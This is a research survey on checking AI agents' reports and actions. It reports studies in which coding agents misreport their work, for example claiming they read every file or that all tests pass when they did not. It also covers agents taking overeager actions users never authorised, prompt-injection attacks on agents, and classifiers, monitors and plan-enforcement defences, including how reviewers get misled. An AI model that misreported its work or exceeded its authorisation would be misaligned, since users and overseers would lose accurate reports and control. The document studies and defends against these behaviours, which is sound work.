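The researchers measured what an agent had read without relying on its account. Before the runs, a program found the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. After each run, it searched for those lines in everything the tools had returned to the model. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its lines appeared there. A file name in a directory listing did not count, and neither did a read command by itself, since a command can fail or return nothing. Lines that reached a subagent, a helper to which the main agent had delegated work, also counted.

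A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). In 622 of those (80.4 per cent), the report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed the work was complete or didn't mention the untouched files. The table gives the number of runs in each group. Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

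| Model | Runs | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | False claim of completeness | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
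| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Smyth and colleagues picked their examples for clarity and low coverage, so this one is not typical. They used deliberately demanding tasks because smaller and simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the overall rates are not estimates for everyday work.

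### The objection that every summary leaves things out

A summary that mentioned everything would be as long as the log, and a reviewer may reasonably search or sample a collection without reading all of it. OverclaimBench allows for this by counting a file as covered if the agent saw one distinctive line from it, even in search results. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent had read less than half of the lines, and none of them counted as misleading.

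Agents could also avoid the label by describing what they had done. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the remaining 120 or so with targeted searches. It had left 54 files untouched, but the judge classified the report as an admission.

This answers the objection well for the 409 false claims of completeness, which make up 52.8 per cent of the incomplete reviews. It is less convincing for the 213 reports that didn't mention the gap. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a module doesn't show its contents to the model, and only 136 of the files had reached the model. Still, the prompt asked the agents how they scoped their reviews, so an agent that didn't mention unread files didn't fully answer the question. The test is also strict in that a single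 untouched file among 519 makes a review incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. A false claim of completeness was therefore not a sign of the worst reviews, but it removed the reason to look further that an admission would have given the user.

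In a second experiment, with six of the models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, which the researchers take as evidence that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. But the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, because more reviews were complete.

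An agent can also read a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked every line. The transcript confirms that the model received the text, but it has no entry showing whether the model examined the argument, so a reader can use it to verify "I read the proof" but not "I checked the proof".

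### What developers catch agents misreporting

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, 22.58 per cent of which involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

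Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the SWE-chat episodes to study what the agents had got wrong. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was false or unsupported. For 339 claims, the records were good enough to classify the error, and some claims fell into more than one category:

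| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Reporting a task as done after pushing the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do items when the directory held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Reporting a fix as part of a set of changes merged before the fix existed |

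In the second category, only 13 claims, or 3.8 per cent of the total, misstated which actions the agent had taken. In most cases, the agent had actually edited the code, run some tests or pushed a change, but then claimed more than that work had achieved.

The 18-to-1 ratio between overstated success and misreported actions partly reflects what users notice. A developer soon finds out that a supposedly fixed program still crashes, but has little reason to check whether the agent ran a particular command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich started from the agents' claims instead of complaints, and found misreported actions. One agent said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push command. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected existing work.

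Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from separate sessions to get an estimate that doesn't depend on complaints. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and 100 of those reports had two or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Some claims remained unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share could be higher. The sample covers only developers who chose to publish their logs. It also comes from the same collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not independent evidence about agents in general.

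After a challenge, settling the complaint took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

### Why "all tests pass" is harder to check than "I edited this file"

A program can check the claim "I edited this file" by looking for a write call that names the file, and can confirm the change by comparing the file before and after. Checking "all tests pass" takes more than one log entry. A checker must find a command that ran the tests, read its output, make sure it covered all of them, and confirm that the agent changed nothing relevant afterwards. The agent in the worked example fails the last check because it made edits after running the tests.

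In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. The log was enough to show that the claim had no support, although the tests might have passed if the agent had run them.

In the harder cases in Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent did run a check. One agent kept only the line of a code checker's output that reported 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and told the user that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside errors. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. A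 checker that looked only for a successful command would have accepted all three claims.

The claim that a bug is fixed needs still more evidence, because it concerns how the software will behave from now on. In a database repair, an agent added code to create some missing tables and assured the user that the tables would exist. The agent had made the edit, but the routine that the new code called discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Someone had to run the repaired software to test the claim, because the log recorded only the edit.

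About 32 per cent of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes like these, and 63 per cent were about actions. The remaining 5 per cent were claims that the agent had not done something, such as "I did not modify the config". The researchers' rule accepted such a claim if no logged action touched the file. The completeness problem affects this rule, because a script can change a file that isn't named in the command that runs it.

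Agents could make outcome claims easier to check by stating what each check covered. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin should have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in, but that it had not yet been checked in the real program. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links each claim in an agent's conclusion to the actions, files and checks behind it, so that a reviewer can trace the claim back to them. For "all tests pass", the reviewer could go straight to the test run, or find that there wasn't one. The paper presents the software as an aid to human review, and the reviewer must still judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

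### Using a language model as the checker

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers and operators often use another language model instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model for the 52.8 per cent of claims that their matching rules couldn't classify. They then tested the model on 99 claims, which they coded by hand without seeing its verdicts.

The hand coding found support in the log for 36 of the claims, while the model found support for 66. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand coding rejected, so an operator who relied on it would have passed more than half of the unsupported claims in the sample. It rejected 7 of the 36 claims that the hand coding accepted. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, not far above chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims lacked support.

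A low kappa is less worrying when most verdicts are the same, because the two raters would then often agree by chance. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and a rule-based check both rejected most answers. They agreed on 77.6 per cent of answers but would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance, so kappa was only 0.09. Verdicts on the 99 claims were more evenly divided and raw agreement was only 56 per cent, so lopsided verdicts don't explain the poor result there.

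The leniency may come partly from the confident tone of agents' reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judge models on customer-service sessions in which some agents claimed success although the database showed they had failed. He measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best result, 0.64, came when the agent's closing message was hidden from the judge. Among the failed sessions, judges were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that claimed success. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

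A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani also reports that, when flagging a tenth of the sessions, it caught 72 per cent of false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. This comparison isn't fair, because the published recall and precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's sample and about 45 per cent of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22 per cent of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the judge's sample. The AUROC figures don't depend on this proportion, so they are stronger evidence that the classifier did better. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current models.

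Model judges do better with narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, they agreed strongly with human annotators on whether an agent had read certain files. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log. A judge may be unnecessary when a program can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the application's final state matched the humans on 113, and a model judge that read the agent's trace matched them on 95.

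OverclaimBench splits the work in a similar way. A program establishes which files the agent touched, and the judge decides only whether the report fits that list. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 per cent of runs. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be consistently too lenient.

The best results so far for checking whole reports come from FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. They told the model which kinds of error to look for and had it give evidence for each verdict. It found 87.0 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 59.7 and 78.8 per cent. FaithDetector's results may overstate its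 accuracy, because the same team devised the categories, labelled the test reports and built the detector. It also flagged some harmless inferences, such as the claim that a successful installation command had created its usual file.

An operator could run a checker like FaithDetector on every report before the user sees it. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on such a checker to train agents, because the agents might learn to write false claims that it doesn't detect. An outside party usually can't run one, since FaithDetector needs the session records as well as the report.

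## Making the agent state its intent before each action

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tests a strict way of checking an agent's declarations before it acts. In this design, the planning model has no tools, so it can get something done only by declaring it first.

### One step of a contract

The design splits the agent into a planner, a strong model that decides what to do next, and an executor, a smaller model that has the tools. The researchers call the executor "trusted", meaning they assume it tries to follow the user's instructions, though it can still make mistakes.

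Suppose a user writes, "Cancel my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx." The planner has already read a list of the jobs in the queue. It now submits a contract with three main parts:

- The goal, in at most 100 words, names the objects, the change, and why the user's request covers it. Here it might be to cancel jobs 4811 and 4835 because they are stale and fall in the user's range.
- The quotation repeats, word for word, the part of the user's message that supports the step, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx".
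- The scope lists the network hosts the step may contact and the folders it may write to.

Ordinary code then checks the contract and rejects it if the quotation doesn't appear in the user's messages, the scope is wider than the operator's settings allow, or the goal contains a command line. Command lines are banned because a planner that could write them would in effect regain the use of its tools.

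The executor receives the contract, the user's original messages and a list of its earlier calls. It works out which parts of the goal the user's messages support, writes a single tool call for those parts, and declines the rest. The call's output goes to the planner, which writes the next contract. The executor sees only a receipt with the size of the output and a code for success or failure.

A valid quotation proves only that the user wrote those words. The executor still has to judge whether "my stale jobs" covers job 4835, but it can't see the queue.

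Wang and colleagues compared contracts to two kinds of review. In both kinds, the planner writes the exact command, and the small model can only approve or decline it as a whole. In blind review, the small model sees the user's messages, earlier commands and the proposed command. In intent-visible review, it also sees the planner's goal and a quotation that code has checked.

### What the contracts recorded

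The main test used 96 requests from AmPermBench, a benchmark of ambiguous instructions for running computer systems. The requests were to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. GPT-6.1-terra was the planner, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the small model.

For every object that changed during a run, a program checked whether the goal of the last contract accepted before the change included the object's name or identifier. This is a completeness check, like the one that found the three extra files in the deletion example. The goals named all 56 changed objects under contracts, 2 of 16 under intent-visible review, and 4 of 54 under blind review.

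The gap is smaller than it looks because reviewed planners named objects in their commands instead. All 16 objects under intent-visible review appeared by name in the command that changed them, as did 39 of the 54 under blind review. A script changed the other 15, selecting them with a filter, but their names had appeared in an earlier command in the same run.

The perfect score for contracts also follows largely from the design, because an executor that can't see the queue can't cancel a job unless the contract names it. The design is still useful to an operator, since the log of contracts contains everything the planner contributed to each action, written in plain language beforehand.

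The planner declared in a contract which objects it would change, the benchmark's tools logged the actual changes, and a script compared the two. The comparison could not catch cases where the planner named the wrong object and then changed it. This happened in all ten runs where a contract led to a wrong change.

### Why a complete record did not make the actions right

An action counted as unauthorised if it changed the wrong target, went beyond the request or touched a protected object. This happened in 10 of 96 runs under contracts, 10 under blind review and 2 under intent-visible review. Agents also did much less under intent-visible review, so the low count is weaker evidence for showing the reviewer the agent's intent than it seems.

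Many runs stopped early because the requests used terms such as "workbench lane" that appeared nowhere in the system, and the agent asked what they meant. Wang and colleagues therefore reran the requests with a sentence explaining the term. The table covers both versions, with 96 runs in each row.

| Requests | Set-up | Runs that changed anything | Runs with an unauthorised change | Share of changing runs | Runs completed safely |
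|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Contracts | 22 | 10 | 45% | 12 |
| Original | Blind review | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Original | Intent-visible review | 9 | 2 | 22% | 7 |
| Clarified | Contracts | 64 | 29 | 45% | 35 |
| Clarified | Blind review | 58 | 25 | 43% | 32 |
| Clarified | Intent-visible review | 37 | 18 | 49% | 19 |
| Clarified | Planner alone, with tools | 35 | 14 | 40% | 21 |

Intent-visible review had two errors in nine runs, too small a sample to show that it made actions more accurate. With the clarified requests, 18 of the 37 runs that made changes went wrong, about the same share as in every other set-up. The set-ups differed mainly in how often the agent acted. Where it acted more, it finished more tasks but also made more mistakes.

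The intent-visible reviewer declined 142 requests in the original runs, while the executor declined 4. But the reviewer approved 48 of the 62 commands that would have changed something (77%), close to the blind reviewer's 55 of 74 (74%). So at most 14 of its refusals were of such commands. Most of the others probably stopped the planner from gathering information, which would also have made the planner less likely to change anything later.

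With the clarified requests, every unauthorised action came from a request that referred to a range of objects, such as all the stale jobs for a series of tickets. When the user gave an exact identifier or a single ticket, no set-up touched the wrong object. For a range, the planner had to decide which objects to include, and neither the executor nor the reviewers could look at the system to check its choice.

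Stricter instructions didn't reduce unauthorised actions. Wang and colleagues told the executor to decline if it couldn't tell from the user's messages that the user wanted this change to these objects. It declined 10 contracts instead of 5, but unauthorised actions went from 29 to 30. The executor has no reason to doubt a contract that names particular jobs and quotes a real request, even when the jobs belong to somebody else.

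Contracts handled 9 of the 48 clarified range requests safely and got 29 wrong. If the only aim were to avoid harm, refusing every range request would have worked better on this benchmark. A less drastic remedy would be to show the user the objects the contract names and ask whether they are the right ones, since the user may be the only person who knows.

### Work the user never asked for

Contracts had a clearer advantage when the planner mixed authorised and unauthorised work. In ten small file-editing tasks, each run three times, the researchers added a harmless request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The code and the small model had the original message, so the extra work was unauthorised. This imitates a planner that picks up a suggestion from a project file and expands the task on its own.

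With contracts, the agent completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 under intent-visible review. It did not do the extra work in either case. Under a contract, the executor could carry out only the part the user had asked for, while the reviewer had to refuse the whole command and wait for the planner to submit a better one. The planner resubmitted the command without the extra work and finished the task in 15 of the reviewed runs, but never did so in 13.

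A quotation check in code caught some of the extra work before any model had to judge it. The check failed whenever the planner quoted the added sentence as its authority, because the user had never written that sentence. This happened 39 times under contracts and 33 times under review. The three failures under contracts occurred because the planner kept quoting the added sentence until the run ended.

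In a second set of tasks, with the extra item hidden in a list of four requested changes, contracts completed all 24 runs and intent-visible review completed 19. Wang and colleagues wrote all these tasks and did not try blind review on them, so the results show that being able to approve part of a request helps, but not how often it would matter in practice.

Contracts are also slow. The median run on the original requests took 179 seconds with contracts, compared with 96 for intent-visible review, 82 for blind review and 25 for the planner working alone. Using a single contract for a whole task to save time led to unauthorised actions in 15 runs on a sample of 30 requests, compared with 3 when each step had its own contract. With a single contract, the executor had to choose the objects itself, which was the hard part of the task.

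### A declaration that nobody reads

Stating an intention might make an agent more careful even if nobody checks the statement. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the strong model its tools back and told it to write a line beginning "INTENT:" before every command that changed something. The line had to name the objects and the change, and quote the user's words authorising it. The researchers also told the model that someone would audit a sample of these lines, but nothing read them during the run.

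Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 96 runs when the agent had to state its intent before each action, and in 15 without this rule. Outcomes differed on seven requests, six of which went wrong only without the rule and one only with it. If the rule made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

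The model often didn't follow the rule. Only 14 of the 30 runs in which it changed something contained the marker anywhere in the output, so the experiment is a poor test of what consistent declarations would do. The marker appeared in 8 of the 10 runs with an unauthorised action, but in only 6 of the other 20. Most of the runs that went wrong therefore included some declaration, so missing declarations don't explain most of the errors.

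An operator who wants an agent to declare its intent before each action has to make the harness refuse any action that lacks a declaration. Under contracts, the planner could act only by declaring its intent.

### Whether a reviewer should see the agent's reasons

A stated reason can help a reviewer understand a command, but it can also lead the reviewer to approve a bad one. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to guard against the second possibility. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier decides whether risky actions may run without asking the user. The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes everything else the agent wrote and the results its tools returned.

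Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains why the agent's messages and tool results are hidden from the classifier. An agent could write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that a target definitely belongs to the agent, and the classifier might believe these claims. Attackers also place hostile instructions in tool results, so hiding those results protects the classifier from prompt injection.

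When the company added the agent's messages and the tool results to what the classifier saw, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help does more than the user would approve. Because the test added both at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's own words. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

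If the context is hidden and the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to somebody else.

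The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted weak evidence as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The quotation in an intent contract has the same weakness, because it can be accurate without authorising the action.

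OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the reviewing model sees the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The paper reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had also approved, and denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. It also reports that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

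Those figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because one company measured misses on real incidents and the other on invented ones. For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the difference comes from the agents and not from what their reviewers could see. Auto-review did help, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

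The results from *Intent Contracts* don't support the fear that stated intent will persuade the reviewer, at least when the planner is honest. The reviewer that saw the intent refused more often than the one that didn't, and with the clarified requests, 19 tasks were completed safely under it, compared with 32 under the other. However, it was instructed to decline any command that didn't match the stated goal, so each goal gave it another reason to refuse. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the quotation was checked only when the reviewer could see the intent.

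Neither result provides much evidence about an agent that is trying to deceive its reviewer, but Wang and colleagues cite two studies that do. In one, by Sreevatsa and colleagues, an untrusted model added explanatory comments to its code, and these improved safety even under deliberate attack. In the other, *Factor(U,T)*, a monitor given only the untrusted model's breakdown of a task could barely distinguish attacks from honest plans, with an AUROC of 0.52, while a monitor given the finished code reached 0.96. Together, the studies suggest that an explanation can be useful when the reviewer also sees the action, but is close to worthless as a substitute for it.

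### Giving the reviewer facts instead of reasons

A reviewer can learn about the situation without relying on the agent's description. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving its classifier facts that software collects directly. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's files. Before the agent publishes code, the software reports whether the destination is public or private. After changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

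Facts about the state of a system still don't show what a command will do to it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October preprint, addresses this by running the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and giving the approver a report of the effects. In one test, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent did so, and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote a source file. A declaration of intent would have been accurate and included a genuine quotation from the user, so comparing the request, intent and command would not have revealed the problem. The sandbox report showed the overwritten file, and the approver blocked the command.

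*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a system that checks the actions of an agent operating a computer without requiring the agent to state its intent. DeAction judges each click or keystroke from the user's request, the current screen and a summary of earlier events. Its best version caught 76.8 per cent of the actions that departed from the user's task, and 89.9 per cent of the actions it flagged were real departures. It did worst when it was given only the agent's previous actions and not what had appeared on the screen. This supports giving reviewers more context, but more context also exposes them to hostile text, and some well-disguised instructions deceived DeAction.

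DeAction's precision would be lower in ordinary use than on the benchmark, where 44 per cent of the actions were departures. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the proper actions. At that rate, if only one action in a hundred were a departure, it would raise about nine false alarms for each departure it caught.

The remaining alternative is to ask the user, but people who face many requests soon stop reading them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked it in 89 per cent of cases. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than they would in their own projects. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single command but 39 per cent of the plans Claude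 presents. Users may reject some plans only because they want a different approach, but they seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a command.

### Plans written before the agent reads anything

The planner that writes intent contracts reads every tool result. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger, the planner could include that action in its next contract. The researchers did not measure how often this would succeed. Two other systems keep such instructions out of the plan by finalizing it before any outside material arrives.

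In Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, an April preprint, a separate planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It lists the actions the request should need, each with a tool and its parameters. The agent then works normally, and code compares every call it attempts with the list:

- If the tool and parameters exactly match an entry, the call runs.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the code blocks the call.
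- If the tool is on the list but the parameters differ, another language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

The last rule exists because models write the same thing in different ways. The planner may write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". With exact matching alone, PlanGuard blocked 27 per cent of legitimate actions in one part of the benchmark and 38 per cent in the other. The model's judgement brought the overall rate down to 1.49 per cent.

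Attacks succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. The first figure is high partly because Gong and Deng told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that its safety training wouldn't mask the effect of the defence. The second is less general than it seems, because the benchmark, InjecAgent, has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, and so mostly tests whether PlanGuard blocks tools outside the plan. It is a weaker test of attacks that use the planned tool with a different account number.

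Catching such an attack depends entirely on the model that judges changed parameters, and that model reads the agent's stated reasoning. A hijacked agent could give it a plausible excuse for the new account number, a risk that led Anthropic to hide the agent's prose. The list is also a set rather than a sequence, so the matching rule, as described, would let an agent make the same approved payment twice.

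*SPA*, an August 2026 preprint by Girrens and Wang, goes further by removing the agent's freedom to choose its calls. The planner writes the whole plan once, as a small program with steps, branches and loops. Code checks the program before any tool runs, and an interpreter then executes it. The interpreter can't add, skip or reorder steps, so nobody needs to compare the actions with the plan afterwards.

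A fixed plan can still carry bad data, such as an attacker's account number, into a legitimate payment. SPA therefore labels every value with its confidentiality C and its integrity I, which is how far the system trusts the value's source. When the labels can be ranked, a value s may pass to a destination d only if C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d). So secret data can't go to a less protected destination, and untrusted data can't enter a tool that requires trusted input. A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

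Each tool step in the program also has a written statement of why the planner included it. The safety check doesn't use this statement and tests only where the data comes from and where it goes. The statement is meant to help with later requests, when the planner has to recognise a stored result from its description because SPA hides the contents.

### What a fixed plan gives up

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted attacks. With the plan fixed but the label check off, attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs (0.4 per cent). None succeeded with the check on, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. When the researchers split the tasks into several requests, that share fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

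The label check stopped about 53 per cent of the single-request runs, usually because the plan passed something from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input. Many ordinary tasks require this. If a user says "Pay the bill in the email", the account number has to come from the email. If the payment tool accepts only trusted data, SPA rejects the plan whether the bill is real or forged. PlanGuard also has trouble with this request, because its planner can predict a payment but can't determine the amount or recipient without access to the email. Gong and Deng acknowledge that this leaves the verifier with nothing to check those details against.

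Neither system handles a task well when it turns out differently from what the planner expected. PlanGuard blocks any tool that isn't on the list, even if the agent has good reason to use it. SPA can follow a branch that the planner foresaw, but it ends the run if a tool fails or the plan doesn't pass its checks. Enforced plans raised task success in experiments by Oota and colleagues, but some of the executors in those experiments could revise the plan or try several candidates. SPA forbids revision because an attacker's text could influence the new version.

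A plan written this early also has to be less specific. A planner that hasn't seen the server can't list the 40 log files it will delete, so it can only commit to a rule, such as deleting every log older than a certain date. Nobody knows which files the rule covers until the program runs.

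## Published descriptions of tools and agents, tested against their behaviour

PlanGuard's planner works from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. A tool's supplier normally writes its description, and most agents use these descriptions to choose tools without seeing the code. The supplier is therefore declaring what the tool will do whenever it is used, and agents act on that declaration whether or not anyone has checked it. Researchers have checked descriptions by reading a tool's code and by running it. When they have only outside access to an agent, they can send it test questions.

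### How agents find tools and each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a weather lookup or a database search. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of these tools from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, specifies that each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes the list to the language model. If the model selects a tool, the client sends the server a call with the inputs filled in, and the server runs the tool's code and returns the result.

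A program can use the schema to check that a call has the right form, for example that the name of a city is text, but not to check that a weather tool only looks up the weather.

A server can also label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) call these labels hints and warn that an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Under the specification, clients must distrust the labels unless they trust the server. According to the maintainers, most clients in practice trust any server the user has installed.

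Agents also delegate work to other agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card with its address, its login requirements and a list of skills, each with a description and examples. According to the A2A Project, other agents read the card to decide whether the agent suits a task. They have little other information because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, A2A is designed for agents whose tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden.

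A provider can validly sign a deceptive card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a November preprint, therefore presents SecCard, a declarative check that looks for deceptive content in a card before any agent relies on it. SecCard doesn't test whether the provider then behaves as advertised.

### Comparing descriptions with source code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a June preprint, compared the descriptions of thousands of published tools with their code. They count a tool as inconsistent if

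(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Here Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its side effects, such as changing files, sending data elsewhere or using a lot of computing power. The described functions must match the actual ones exactly, so a missing function is as much a fault as an extra one. Side effects only have to pass a completeness check like the one for the deleted files. The description must include every actual effect, but it may also include effects that never happen.

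Suppose a developer describes a tool as "Search local files by name". If the tool also searches cloud storage, it has an undeclared function. If it searches only local files but sends the search term to a remote server, it has an undeclared side effect.

The researchers' checker, DCIChecker, works in five steps:

1. It scans the server's source code for the usual ways of registering a tool, and extracts each tool's name, inputs, description and main function.
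2. It follows calls from the main function to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and gathers their code. It leaves out routine utilities and makes a separate list of calls that could have side effects, such as network requests.
3. It gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the description and the code, and asks whether they are consistent.
4. It asks the same model, separately, whether they are inconsistent.
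5. If both answers give the same label, including the same type of mismatch, it accepts that label. Otherwise, it asks the model to weigh the two explanations against the code and decide.

Steps 3 and 4 put the same question to the model in opposite words, because the wording of a question tends to sway its answer. On 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, the question about consistency found 47.2 per cent of the mismatches. The question about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. The full procedure found 97.5 per cent of the mismatches, and 96.0 per cent of the tools it flagged did have one. It needed the deciding step for 153 of the 400 tools.

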